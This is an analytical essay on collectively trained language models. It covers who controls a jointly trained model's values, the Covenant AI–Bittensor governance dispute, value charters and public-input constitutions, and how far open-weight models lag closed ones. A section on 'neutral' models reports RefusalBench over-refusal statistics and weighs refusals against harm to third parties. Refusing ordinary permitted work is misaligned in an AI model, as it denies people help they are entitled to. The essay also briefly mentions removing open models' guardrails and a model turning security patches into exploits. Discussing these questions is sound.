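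Post-training can also weaken what a model learned in pretraining, as Tice and colleagues found with the leanings they had put in. If a collective pretrains its own model and then fine-tunes it on Llama's conversations, the result might reflect the collective's character less than if it had downloaded Llama and fine-tuned it on conversations written by its members.

A lack of knowledge is a better reason to pretrain. Examples can teach a model to be polite in Welsh only if it already knows Welsh, and a model that has read almost nothing about a community's customs can't apply them in new cases. Even then, the group could continue pretraining an existing model on a few billion tokens of its own text instead of starting from scratch. The AI Alliance's Tapestry allows for both approaches. It is to begin with an existing open-weights base and move to its own base models when it has enough compute,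 data and experience, and its working group on values covers continued pretraining as well as post-training.

A collective could settle much of this with one experiment. It would pretrain one model on a standard corpus and another on text it had filtered by its own standards, then give both the same post-training. A third model would start from the standard base and train on the collective's text afterward. The collective would compare all three in unfamiliar situations, fine-tune them on something unrelated, and compare them again. With 6.9 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens each, the two pretraining runs would take about 4 × 10²² FLOP together, or two-thirds of what INTELLECT-1 needed.

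## Who decides what a jointly trained model values

The people who lend their machines to a joint training run may not be the ones who choose the filters, example conversations and graders that give the model its values. They supply the compute and can withdraw it. Whoever chooses the data and training objectives decides most of what the model will favor or refuse, and whoever controls the rules and the money decides who may join, who gets paid and whether the run continues.

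Contributors may so far have supplied machines while a small team made every decision that affects the models' values. Four training runs have public records good enough to test this hypothesis.

| Run | Machines | Data and objectives | Rules and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 30 approved sponsors | Prime Intellect, with staff from Arcee AI and Hugging Face | Prime Intellect; sponsors donated their compute |
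| Consilience 40B | Approved providers | Nous Research | Nous Research, through a program on the Solana blockchain |
| Covenant-72B | At least 70 blockchain identities | Covenant AI and its research partners | Covenant AI ran the project; Bittensor issued the pay |
| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis and 176 outside operators | Pluralis | Pluralis |

### What contributors could influence

FineWeb-Edu, a corpus selected by a filter trained on Llama's ratings of how educational web pages are, initially made up 55 percent of INTELLECT-1's training mix. About four-fifths of the way through the run, Jaghouar and colleagues raised its share to 80 percent, halved the share of code, and dropped DCLM and the mathematical text, because the model already predicted code much better than ordinary text. This was a reasonable technical decision, but it also gave Llama's ratings more influence over the model. Jaghouar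 and colleagues don't mention consulting the sponsors.

The team then turned the base model into an assistant, in part by training it to match the probabilities that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B assigned to possible next tokens. This can pass on more of a model's behavior than training on its finished answers would.

INTELLECT-1 also provides the one partial exception. Arcee AI, a company that builds and customizes models, was a sponsor. Three of its employees co-wrote the technical report, and the team used Arcee's software to generate fine-tuning data and combine versions of the model. Hugging Face also lent compute, and one of its employees co-wrote the report. So two contributors had people on the team that shaped the model, but the other sponsors apparently got no such role in return for their machines.

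Covenant-72B was open to many more people, but its contributors had even less choice. Covenant AI prepared the text in advance, stored it online and assigned each contributor a share. The copying test lowered the score of anyone whose update didn't fit the assigned text, so a contributor who used other text, even if it was better, could have lost money. Lidin and colleagues fine-tuned the model "offline", outside the network, so contributors took no part in the stage that probably did most to shape how the assistant responds to users.

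Nous Research chose the data for Consilience, and later moved on to other models without reporting a vote by the people who had supplied machines. The models appear under the name of a separate Psyche Foundation, but the foundation's Hugging Face page lists Nous Research's chief scientist and chief technology officer as members.

Outsiders didn't always supply most of the computing power for Pluralis-8B either. At one moment, Avraham and colleagues' public dashboard for the project showed Pluralis providing 92 percent of it and contributors 8 percent. No more than 61 nodes had joined by then, so this was probably early in the 40-day run, and the outsiders' share must have grown later.

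Contributors had some influence over how long training lasted. Prime Intellect chose a learning-rate schedule that let it train on more or fewer tokens depending on how much compute people offered, and Covenant AI extended its schedule when participation fell. A contributor who disliked the training data could leave, which might shorten the run but wouldn't change the data.

The arrangement wasn't deceptive, because the organizers named their datasets and people could inspect them before joining. Covenant AI also released its models under the Apache license, which lets anyone modify and redistribute them. A contributor who dislikes how the assistant behaves can retrain it, given enough money and skill. For most contributors, the right to modify the model is more useful than a vote would have been, because the 70 participants were strangers who joined for the pay and had no shared values to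 vote for.

### Covenant AI's exit from Bittensor

A team that controls its data can still depend on someone else for money. Bittensor consists of many projects called subnets, each with its own token. The network's payments to a subnet, called emissions, depend partly on how much investors buy and sell that subnet's token. Covenant AI ran three subnets.

On 9 April 2026, Sam Dare, the founder of Covenant, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. He called the network's claim that no single party controls it "a lie" and its governance "decentralization theatre". According to The Block, Dare accused Jacob Steeves, Bittensor's co-founder, of suspending payments to Covenant's subnets, taking away the team's power to moderate its own channels, declaring its infrastructure obsolete without any process, and visibly selling tokens during disputes to pressure the company.

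Steeves replied the next day, as reported in The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). "I do not have the ability to suspend emissions," he wrote. He said he had sold some of his tokens because the three subnets weren't running and were destroying nearly all the tokens they would otherwise have paid out. Those sales changed the subnets' payments just as anyone's would. He admitted he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts he described as honest criticism, and said he didn't know what the infrastructure charge meant.

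The two accounts of the payments can be reconciled. If payments follow the market, a large holder can reduce them by selling, without any special power over them. Steeves put his sales at less than 1 percent of what he had invested in Dare's teams. A supporter of his, quoted in TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism*, put them at roughly 5 percent of his tokens. Both figures could be right because they measure different things. The best test of Dare's claim would be how far the payments fell, which neither outlet reports.

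#### Who can change Bittensor's rules

Dare's wider charge, that a few people control the network, has better support. Bittensor's *Governance* explains that, as of mid-2026, changing the network's software required two of three keys held by the Opentensor Foundation, the organization behind Bittensor. In its roadmap, Bittensor calls this a "centralized model" that was useful for getting started. In principle, two keyholders could rewrite the payment rules, even if Steeves alone couldn't. This doesn't prove that Steeves directs the keyholders, as Dare alleged, but Steeves didn't answer that allegation.

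In December 2024, Bittensor's *Governance* described a Senate of leading delegates, a majority of whom had to approve each proposal. By mid-2026 the developers had removed the Senate, and there was no voting on the blockchain. This is hard to reconcile with Opentensor Foundation's *The Bittensor Delegates Charter*, which describes openness and decentralization as "immutably written" into the code.

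Bittensor's *Governance Plan* describes a planned replacement. Two of the three keyholders would first approve a proposal from a selected group of up to 20 people. The proposal would then go to at most 32 reviewers, half owners of highly priced subnets and half large token holders. If they didn't vote to stop it within a period of one to two days, it would pass automatically. Stopping it would take 17 votes if all 32 seats were filled. People who only lend GPUs would have no seats. The system was not yet in use in August 2026.

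Steeves also promised to change how subnet ownership is transferred. TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* describes a plan to let investors who commit their tokens for the long term take over subnets more than a year old. Another plan would allow a vote to switch off payments to subnets that abuse the system. So Bittensor may openly create the power that Steeves said he lacked, though using it would require a vote.

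#### What a collective can learn from the split

Contributors and investors had depended on Dare as much as he had depended on Steeves. Within hours of the announcement, about 37,000 TAO (Bittensor's main token), worth roughly $10 million, left Dare's holdings in Covenant's subnets. TAO's price fell by 15 percent or more, and TAO Daily cites estimates of over $300 million in losses across the subnets' tokens. Many in the community called it a "rug pull", in which a founder cashes out and leaves other investors with the losses.

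The dispute shows that a team can lose its funding, its contributors and its place on a network over an argument unrelated to training. Neither man accused the other of tampering with training data or the model's behavior, so the dispute doesn't show that a network's founder can change what a model values. Covenant-72B was already finished, but if the same argument had broken out halfway through pretraining, the model might never have been completed, regardless of what its organizers wanted it to value.

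Covenant AI could leave with its staff, code and published weights, but Bittensor kept the subnet, where Steeves soon started Teutonic. TAO Daily presented the change as a move from "a single team's coordination" to open competition. For a group with its own values, open competition may be worse, because no team is responsible for the winning model's values.

A collective that wants less exposure could pay its contributors through ordinary contracts, which courts can enforce, but it would lose the speculative money that tokens bring in.

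### Whether a model can be neutral

Nous Research proposes leaving the choice of values to the user. It calls Hermes 4.3 "neutrally-aligned" and attributes the model's top rank on RefusalBench, the company's own test of refusals, to its being "helpful and aligned to the user's values".

The announcement gives no RefusalBench score for Hermes 4.3, but Nous Research published scores for the previous generation in its *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025). RefusalBench has 166 prompts in 32 categories that leading models usually decline, and a higher score generally means fewer refusals. The largest Hermes 4 model scored 57.1 percent in its reasoning mode, compared with about 18 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 17 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Hermes 4 was much more compliant than those two models, though it was far from answering every prompt.

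There is a good case for building a model this way. Millions of people with different moral views may use the same model, and a developer that refuses a request imposes its own view on all of them. A novelist who wants a convincing racist character, or a nurse who asks about lethal doses, usually has a legitimate reason. Adults are also legally responsible for what they do with the answer. Nous Research describes the ideal as "maximal individual agency", and a model that follows its user comes closer to that than one with a long list of forbidden subjects.

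But a request often affects someone other than the user. Suppose a landlord asks for a letter that will frighten a tenant into leaving before the lease ends. A model that writes it takes the landlord's side, and the tenant has no say because only the landlord is talking to the model. It can also be unclear who counts as the user. If a bank puts the model on its website and a customer asks how to avoid the bank's fees, the model has to follow either the bank or the customer.

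Nous Research reversed the scoring in three of RefusalBench's 32 categories (harm to minors, human trafficking, and suicide and self-harm) so that a refusal counts as the right answer. Most people would agree with that decision, but it is still a value choice built into the benchmark.

Training a model to follow the user is therefore a value choice. It is often defensible, and it suits a group whose main value is individual freedom. A union that wants its model to refuse to help employers identify strikers would need a model that doesn't always follow the user. It might still find a permissive model a convenient starting point, because there would be fewer of another developer's refusals to undo.

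### Four ways to choose values on purpose

Some groups have tried to write their values down or build them into how they work together.

| Approach | Who took part | Measured effect on behavior |
|---|---|---|
| BigScience's charter for BLOOM | Researchers in an open international workshop | No comparison with a model made without it |
| Apertus's charter | The Swiss project team, with a small survey of residents | No known test of the charter alone |
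| Collective Constitutional AI | About 1,000 American adults, with Anthropic's researchers | Yes, against a model trained on Anthropic's principles |
| Project Tapestry | Invited researchers, companies and public bodies | Early tests, with no significant change in open-ended behavior |

BigScience was a year-long workshop that produced BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on a French public supercomputer in 2022. More than 1,000 researchers signed up. They adopted an ethical charter with values such as inclusivity, openness and multilingualism, and the training data reflects those values. Participants chose and documented the sources for about 62 percent of the text, and fluent speakers helped set the filters for the rest. This is the nearest precedent for a large group choosing its own pretraining data. BigScience tested BLOOM for some social biases but did not train a comparison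 model on ordinary data, so nobody can say how much the charter changed BLOOM's behavior.

The Apertus team wrote a charter based on Swiss constitutional traditions, such as neutrality and seeking consensus, and used it in post-training. For contested subjects, a language model scored possible answers against the charter, and training favored the higher-scoring ones. The team also surveyed a small sample of Swiss residents, who broadly agreed with the principles. Their agreement is useful evidence that the charter wasn't eccentric, but approving finished principles is a much weaker form of participation than writing them.

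#### Public input into written principles

Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) let the public write the principles in *Collective Constitutional AI*, a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. About 1,000 Americans proposed statements about how an AI should behave and voted on each other's proposals. Software sorted the voters into two groups with different patterns of opinion. The researchers then favored statements that did well in both groups, using a score that is roughly:

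consensus = share agreeing in group 1 × share agreeing in group 2

Suppose group 1 has 700 people and group 2 has 300. If 99 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second support a statement, its overall support is 81 percent but its score is 0.40. A statement with 80 percent support in both groups scores 0.64, so it ranks higher despite slightly lower overall support. The rule prevents a large group from outvoting a small one through size alone.

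The researchers merged similar statements, reworded them as instructions and trained one model on the result and another on Anthropic's own principles. The publicly guided model showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability. The two models did about equally well on language and mathematics and had similar political leanings. This is the strongest evidence of the four that public input can change a model's behavior, although the change was modest. Anthropic still supplied the base model, chose the method and edited the list, so the public influenced one stage of training.

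#### Tapestry's shared base

Project Tapestry gives each partner a copy of a shared base model to adapt. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* names 46 people who attended the project's first planning workshop, held in Paris and online in May 2026. They came from many countries and from organizations such as BharatGen, EPFL, IBM and NVIDIA, but they were specialists and officials, and nobody had elected them to speak for a culture.

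Christopher Nguyễn of the software company Aitomatic, one of the organizers, named "anti-capture" as a central principle, meaning that a partner shouldn't lose what it helped build because another member changes its strategy. He wants the architecture to guarantee this, since promises can be broken. Each partner would continue training the base model on its own data and could send back the change in weights without the data. Reviewers would then decide which changes to merge, much as the maintainers of an open-source program decide which code to accept.

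AI Alliance promises that the values partners choose in post-training "never leak into the shared global base". That may be true of fine-tuning, which partners can keep private. But the updates they send back come from training on local text, which also reflects values. The people who review those updates will therefore be making decisions about values, even if they only mean to check quality.

The workshop also discussed removing a partner's update later, which is difficult once other partners have trained on top of it. Suppose a weight starts at 1.00 and partner A raises it to 1.10. Partner B then trains from 1.10 and lowers the weight to 1.06. Subtracting A's change leaves 0.96, but B lowered the weight only because A had raised it, so A's influence on B's work remains. To remove it completely, Tapestry would have to return to the version before A's update and repeat all the later training.

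In May the AI Alliance was still working out Tapestry's governance, legal structure and funding. Who appoints the reviewers matters more for the base model's values than most of the technical plans.

### When members disagree

A group can train one compromise model or let its members adapt a shared base model in different ways. A single model is cheaper to test and maintain, and members can improve it together. It also gives the group one position to defend in public, which may be what a church or a political party wants.

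Compromise works best on subjects where people already mostly agree. The consensus score in *Collective Constitutional AI* ranks divisive statements low, so the final principles give little guidance on the questions that split the two groups. When someone asks about those questions, the model will rely on its other training, and the group may end up with a borrowed dataset's position on the subjects its members care about most. Training on raters' majority preferences has the opposite problem, since it can nearly erase the minority's answers.

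Separate versions avoid much of this, and they need surprisingly little extra compute. By Covenant-72B's token counts for fine-tuning and pretraining:

10 × 14.8 billion ÷ 1,100 billion ≈ 13 percent.

Fine-tuning a separate version for each of ten members would add about 13 percent to the compute used for the base model. This excludes RL and the work of writing good examples, which would probably cost a small member more than the GPUs. A rich member could end up with a carefully made model while a poor one has to use the default, so a collective that takes equality seriously would need to share money and staff as well as weights.

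Members also need their own copy of the base, which a network with unextractable weights couldn't give them.

Even with separate versions, members would have to agree on the base model's training text, because fine-tuning may not fully override its influence. They would also have to decide whether to prohibit anything in every version, such as helping someone build a weapon. A collective can write that limit into its membership agreement and expel a partner who breaks it, but the partner will still have the weights.

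## What would remain if frontier weights stopped being released

A collective has the most reason to pretrain its own base model if it can't download a better one, but as of December 2026 it still can. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and Amazon published those of Ergo on 1 December. According to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news report, Mistral, Meta, NVIDIA and Thinking Machines also released open models that autumn, though Chinese developers still made most of the popular ones.

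### How far open models are behind

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures an open model's lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was level with Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. The lag grows until someone releases a better open model, so by 3 December it was 93 days. For Ergo, the best American open model, it was 177 days.

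Epoch AI measures the lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of the tasks models can finish. Hugging Face's autumn report, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026), uses a composite ranking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds figures for particular skills.

| What the measure covers | Lag of the best open weights | Source |
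|---|---|---|
| General capability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks completed | about 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Composite ranking, autumn 2026 | 2 to 5 months | Hugging Face's report, via 凤凰网 |
| Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months | Epoch AI |

A four-month lag can matter a good deal. By Mozilla's estimate, the length of the tasks that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)) as models that trail them by 4.4 months.

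The true lag may be longer. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But private testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may serve degraded versions and make the gap look too large. Open models also do much worse in some fields than in others. On a test of scientific work, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13, while most open models scored below 10.

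### Why developers might stop

One reason developers might stop releasing frontier weights is that free weights let other companies sell a model without paying to train it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Fireworks, which hosts open models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. The developers of those models don't necessarily get a share of the revenue. Some developers already hold back strong models. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Meta's Muse Spark as available only through the companies' own services, although both also publish the weights of smaller models.

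Open releases can still make money for developers. In August 2026 DeepSeek became the most requested developer on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. It then raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, according to Mozilla. NVIDIA and AMD also have a reason to release models, because free models help them sell chips. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* reports that these two companies published more new model repositories than anyone else in the first seven months of 2026, many of them tuned for the companies' own hardware. China may benefit from open releases too. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), written for a commission that advises the US Congress, warns that the United States risks losing users worldwide and, as a result, the power to set technical standards.

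Governments could also force developers to stop releasing weights. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, officials in Washington discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) describes the motives as preventing a serious cyberattack and protecting the American lead, and reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, opposed a ban. The administration backed off after protests from Silicon Valley, and its AI framework left out open models, as Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) explains.

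Officials also had milder options. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes procurement rules and public pressure on companies that use Chinese models. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports on a plan for compulsory disclosure. None of these measures would stop a Chinese company from publishing weights. A collective in Nairobi could still download them, but one in Chicago might have to choose between using an older model and taking a legal risk. Uko (2026) points out in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that even a full ban would be hard to enforce because so many people already have copies.

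The US government has intervened more directly in closed releases. In June 2026 it asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6 and made Anthropic suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). A government willing to do that could also tell a company not to publish weights, but it would have to act before they were published.

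A Chinese restriction would matter more to collectives, because the strongest open weights come from China. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that China's Commerce Ministry has met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss export controls on closed and open models. The proposals included simple licenses for weaker models and closer monitoring of stronger ones. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) adds that the controls might extend to training data. The talks began in June. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* found no published regulation behind the reports. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the talks haven't ended open releases.

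The safety case for withholding weights is that anyone can remove an open model's guardrails, and its developer can't withdraw the model once it's released. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. Withholding weights does little for safety, though, if a competitor publishes a similar model a month later. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes making safety tests a condition of market access for all models, open or closed, so developers could still publish any model that passed.

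### Three kinds of release stop

These pressures are greatest for the most capable models, so developers will most likely withhold only those. Baker McKenzie's *Thought for the week* uses the term "selective openness" for a policy that China seems to be considering, in which good-enough models stay open and the most advanced do not. If developers published each model a year after launching it, the lag would grow from about four months to at least twelve, but a collective would still receive new base models far better than anything trained over the internet so far. It would therefore have little reason to pretrain its own model for the sake of capability.

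If only American developers stopped releasing weights, the best open model would still be Kimi K3.1 Pro. If only Chinese developers stopped, it would be Ergo, and by Raschka's figures the lag would grow from about three months to about six. The longer-term loss could be greater. According to 华尔街见闻, most American open models with more than 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted or converted versions of Chinese ones. Without new Chinese weights, American developers would have to train more of their own base models from scratch, as NVIDIA, Thinking Machines and Arcee AI already do.

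A collective would be left without new near-frontier weights only if all developers stopped releasing them. This seems the least likely case, because companies in rival countries would have to stop at about the same time, and any one of them could win users by starting again. A serious attack carried out with an open model, or an agreement between the US and China, might make them all stop. Even then, Ai2 and Marin might keep publishing, since their models are well behind the frontier, unless new rules covered them too.

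### How quickly a frozen model falls behind

Weights that people have already downloaded would still work if somebody kept them. Large models are less certain to be kept than small ones, because models with more than 100 billion parameters account for only about 1 percent of Hugging Face downloads among models of known size. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each, which fits on a large hard drive, so a collective could afford to store the model long before it could afford to run it.

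Epoch AI finds that the best closed models have gained about 14 ECI points a year since September 2024. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, it scored 157.3 and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5. If Kimi K3 were the last strong open model and the trend continued, the gap after t years would be roughly:

5 + 14 × t

| Time after Kimi K3's release | Best closed model | Kimi K3 | Gap | A past gap of similar size |
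|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 162.5 | 157.3 | 5 | GPT-5 (August 2025) to GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) |
| One year | 176.5 | 157.3 | 19 | o1 (December 2024) to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) |
| Three years | 204.5 | 157.3 | 47 | Llama 2 70B (July 2023) to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) |

After three years, then, Kimi K3 would be about as dated as Llama 2 70B was in mid-2026.

The formula also works reasonably well on an older model, DeepSeek-R1, which was 3 points behind the best closed model when it came out in January 2025. Less than 17 months later it was 23 points behind Claude Fable 5, and the formula gives 22. However, three years is a long time to extend a straight line, and the gap would grow faster if AI sped up the companies' own research.

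A frozen model doesn't get worse at the work it can already do, and its users can improve it. DeepSeek built V3, R1 and the May 2025 update of R1 on the same pretrained weights. Their scores were 133.1, 139.7 and 142.0, so better post-training alone added about 9 points in five months, equal to more than seven months of progress at the frontier's pace. A collective is unlikely to repeat this with Kimi K3, because much of DeepSeek's gain came from applying large-scale RL to reasoning for the first time, and newer models have already had a lot of that training.

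### What continued pretraining can refresh

A collective can also resume next-token training on newer text, which works well for adding knowledge the model lacks. This makes more sense when the new material is too large or too varied to put in the model's prompt, such as ten years of case law, a new programming language or a large collection of Welsh books. If a country rewrites its eviction law in 2028, a tenants' union could train a 2026 model on the new statute, court rulings and advice pages, but for a single law it would be cheaper to put the text in the prompt.

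Further training of an already released model is a poor way to catch up with the frontier. A few billion extra tokens add little general ability to a model already trained on tens of trillions, and they don't increase its parameter count. They may weaken whatever leanings the model picked up from its original training text, but they don't remove them.

Training on new text can also make a model forget older skills. Developers usually prevent this by mixing in some of the original data, but a collective often can't get that data. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. The collective would have to substitute public text and test for lost skills. If it started from a finished assistant, it would probably also have to repeat some of the post-training.

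The largest models are difficult to train further because they need so much memory. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active. Training it on 100 billion tokens would take about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly half of what INTELLECT-1 needed. But at the usual 16 bytes per parameter, the training state would fill 17.6 terabytes, so each full copy would need more than 90 B200 GPUs, compared with eight for a Covenant-72B contributor. A collective would do better to choose a smaller frozen model or split the large one among its members.

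### Public data and published methods

Public corpora such as FineWeb and DCLM would remain available if weight releases stopped, because many groups have copies. They would go out of date, and chatbots have written a growing share of the newer web pages that could replace them. A collective that wants text written by people might therefore come to value the older corpora more.

Published methods would remain too, and they may be more valuable than any single set of weights. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the training compute developers need to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. A collective benefits from the improvements behind this trend only if somebody publishes them. Companies that stopped releasing weights for commercial reasons would probably also publish fewer methods.

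A comparison of two models trained with similar compute suggests that the unpublished details matter a lot. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, slightly less than the Swiss team used for Apertus. Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on the ECI, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 scores 129. Ai2 found that its own Olmo 3 was close to Qwen 2.5 and that Apertus was weaker than Olmo 3. The comparison is rough because Ai2 tested base models, whereas Kimi K2.5 has had extensive post-training, and because Apertus is older and covers many small languages. Even so, a public project with about the same compute produced a much weaker model. Developers can't tell from Moonshot's weights how to close that gap, but they can follow and improve the recipes that Marin, Ai2 and the Apertus team publish.

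### Training on closed models' answers

As long as companies sell access to closed models, a collective could pay one to write training examples. It would then benefit from progress at the frontier without ever seeing the weights. Covenant-72B-Chat's fine-tuning used 14.8 billion tokens. If Claude Fable 5 wrote that much at its list price of $50 per million tokens, the bill would be:

14,800 × $50 = $740,000.

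GLM-5.2, an open model, would cost about $65,000 at $4.40 per million.

The terms of service are a bigger obstacle than the price. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use outputs to train competing models. Albergotti writes in *Washington confronts China's open-source models* (2026) that American labs regard Chinese open models as "essentially stolen goods" because their developers trained them partly on American models' answers. A collective that did the same could lose its account or face a lawsuit. If it published its training data, as an open project should, it would also be easier to catch than a secretive company. The legal position is less clear for a group that never agreed to the terms and downloads a dataset of such answers from someone else.

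Frozen open models avoid most of this trouble. DeepSeek released R1 under a license that explicitly allows others to train on its answers. But a frozen teacher doesn't improve, so after a few years a collective would have to get further gains from RL or its members' work.

Either kind of teacher also passes on visible habits such as its tone and refusals. A collective can limit this by using model-written answers only where a program can check them, as in mathematics and much of programming. It can ask its members to write the examples about rent, religion or strikes.

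### What "competitive" could mean

People who ask whether a collective's model could be competitive may have any of three standards in mind.

| Standard | Level in mid-2026 | What happens to it after a full release stop |
|---|---|---|
| The best frozen open model | Kimi K3, at 157 ECI points | It rises only as people train the old weights further |
| The closed frontier | Claude Fable 5, at 162 | It rises by about 14 points a year, if the trend holds |
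| Good enough for the group's own uses | Depends on the task | It rises as members come to expect more |

Matching the best frozen model is the standard that matters for deciding whether to pretrain. If a collective's own base model is worse, members who want capability will fine-tune the frozen one, and the only case for the new model will be its values or its knowledge of their community. Collectives are far from that level. INTELLECT-1 scores 100 on the ECI. Covenant-72B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which scores 114, or 43 points below Kimi K3. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since raised the target, but the target would barely move if releases stopped completely.

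The largest companies would keep improving their closed models, so a collective would have to improve its own faster to close the gap. That gap may matter to a group that competes with those companies for customers or has to defend itself against attacks by the newest models, but it matters much less to a parish or a tenants' union.

Many groups can sensibly settle for a model that is good enough, and some tasks need surprisingly little capability. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs offline on a phone. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, only 17 percent named poor model performance as a challenge with open models, while 27 percent named the cost of infrastructure. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but it had no obvious reason to exaggerate infrastructure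 costs.

Other uses require a much more capable model. Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, which is surely an exaggeration. They also say that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that businesses now pay for. If they are roughly right, the minimum ECI score for paid programming is somewhere between 140 and 157, well above the score of any model that a collective has pretrained over the internet. A collective of programmers would therefore want to keep Kimi K3's weights, whatever else it trained.

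## How far collectives could get: compute, money and time

Whether a collective could pretrain a model as good as Kimi K3 depends largely on how much computing power it can gather and how quickly. In December 2025, Epoch AI forecast that training over the internet would probably be technically feasible even at the scale of the largest companies' runs, but that collectives were unlikely to gather that much computing power this decade.

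According to Epoch AI, the largest training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest known company run, xAI's Grok 4. The largest active network, Covenant AI's Templar, was about 300 times slower than a frontier data center. Compute for internet runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs, so the gap was shrinking fourfold a year. Epoch AI calculated that internet runs would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held.

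Fourfold gains each year for five and a half years would close a gap of about 2,000 times, so the starting gap must have been larger than 1,000 times. This is consistent with Consilience 40B, which used about 1,700 times less compute than Grok 4.

The 300-fold gap in speed also looks too small. Epoch AI put Templar's throughput at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, but Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP over about 90 days, an average of only 6 × 10¹⁶ per second. Epoch AI's figure is close to the maximum rated speed of 200 B200 GPUs, so it may have used the theoretical maximum for Templar while assuming 30 percent of the maximum for the data center. At the speed Covenant-72B's contributors actually achieved, the gap is nearer 5,000-fold.

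Most of the inputs have changed since then:

| Input | End of 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest internet run | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP (Consilience 40B) | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP (Covenant-72B) |
| Largest known company run | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | about 10²⁷ FLOP (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Gap between them | about 1,700× | about 2,100× |
| Yearly growth of internet runs | 20×, measured from 2020 | 3× to 5×, measured from INTELLECT-1 |
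| Yearly growth of frontier runs | 5× | 5× |
| Largest data center, in H100 GPUs or their equivalent | 300,000 | 700,000 |

The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from the New York Times, cited in Parekh (2026) in *AI*, which counted nearly an octillion calculations. The data center figure is from Epoch AI, which puts the cost of that site, built for Anthropic, at $35 billion.

The gap in compute has widened slightly in the past year, although Brukhman (2026) argues in *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* that decentralized networks are closing the gap faster than either the United States or China. Twentyfold growth would have supported that claim.

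Some excellent models need much less compute than GPT-6 Astra, though. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including post-training. That limit is only about 200 times the compute used for Covenant-72B. In a comment on the post, Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest models, Fable and Mythos, could still have used more.

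### How much computing power other networks have gathered

Epoch AI looked at three precedents to estimate how large a training network could become. The first was Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate how proteins move. At its peak it reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. If a training network ran at that speed for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it would do:

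2.43 × 10¹⁸ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is about 40 times Covenant-72B's total and similar to the compute behind GPT-4. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that protein simulation is a very different workload, so the number gives only a rough idea of scale. They also report that the project had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak. Each averaged only about 8 trillion operations per second.

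Home hardware has improved enough that Epoch AI's estimate is now about ten times too low. The workers in Pluralis-8B, more than half of which used gaming cards, averaged about 84 trillion operations per second while training. A network of 280,000 such workers could do about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's total.

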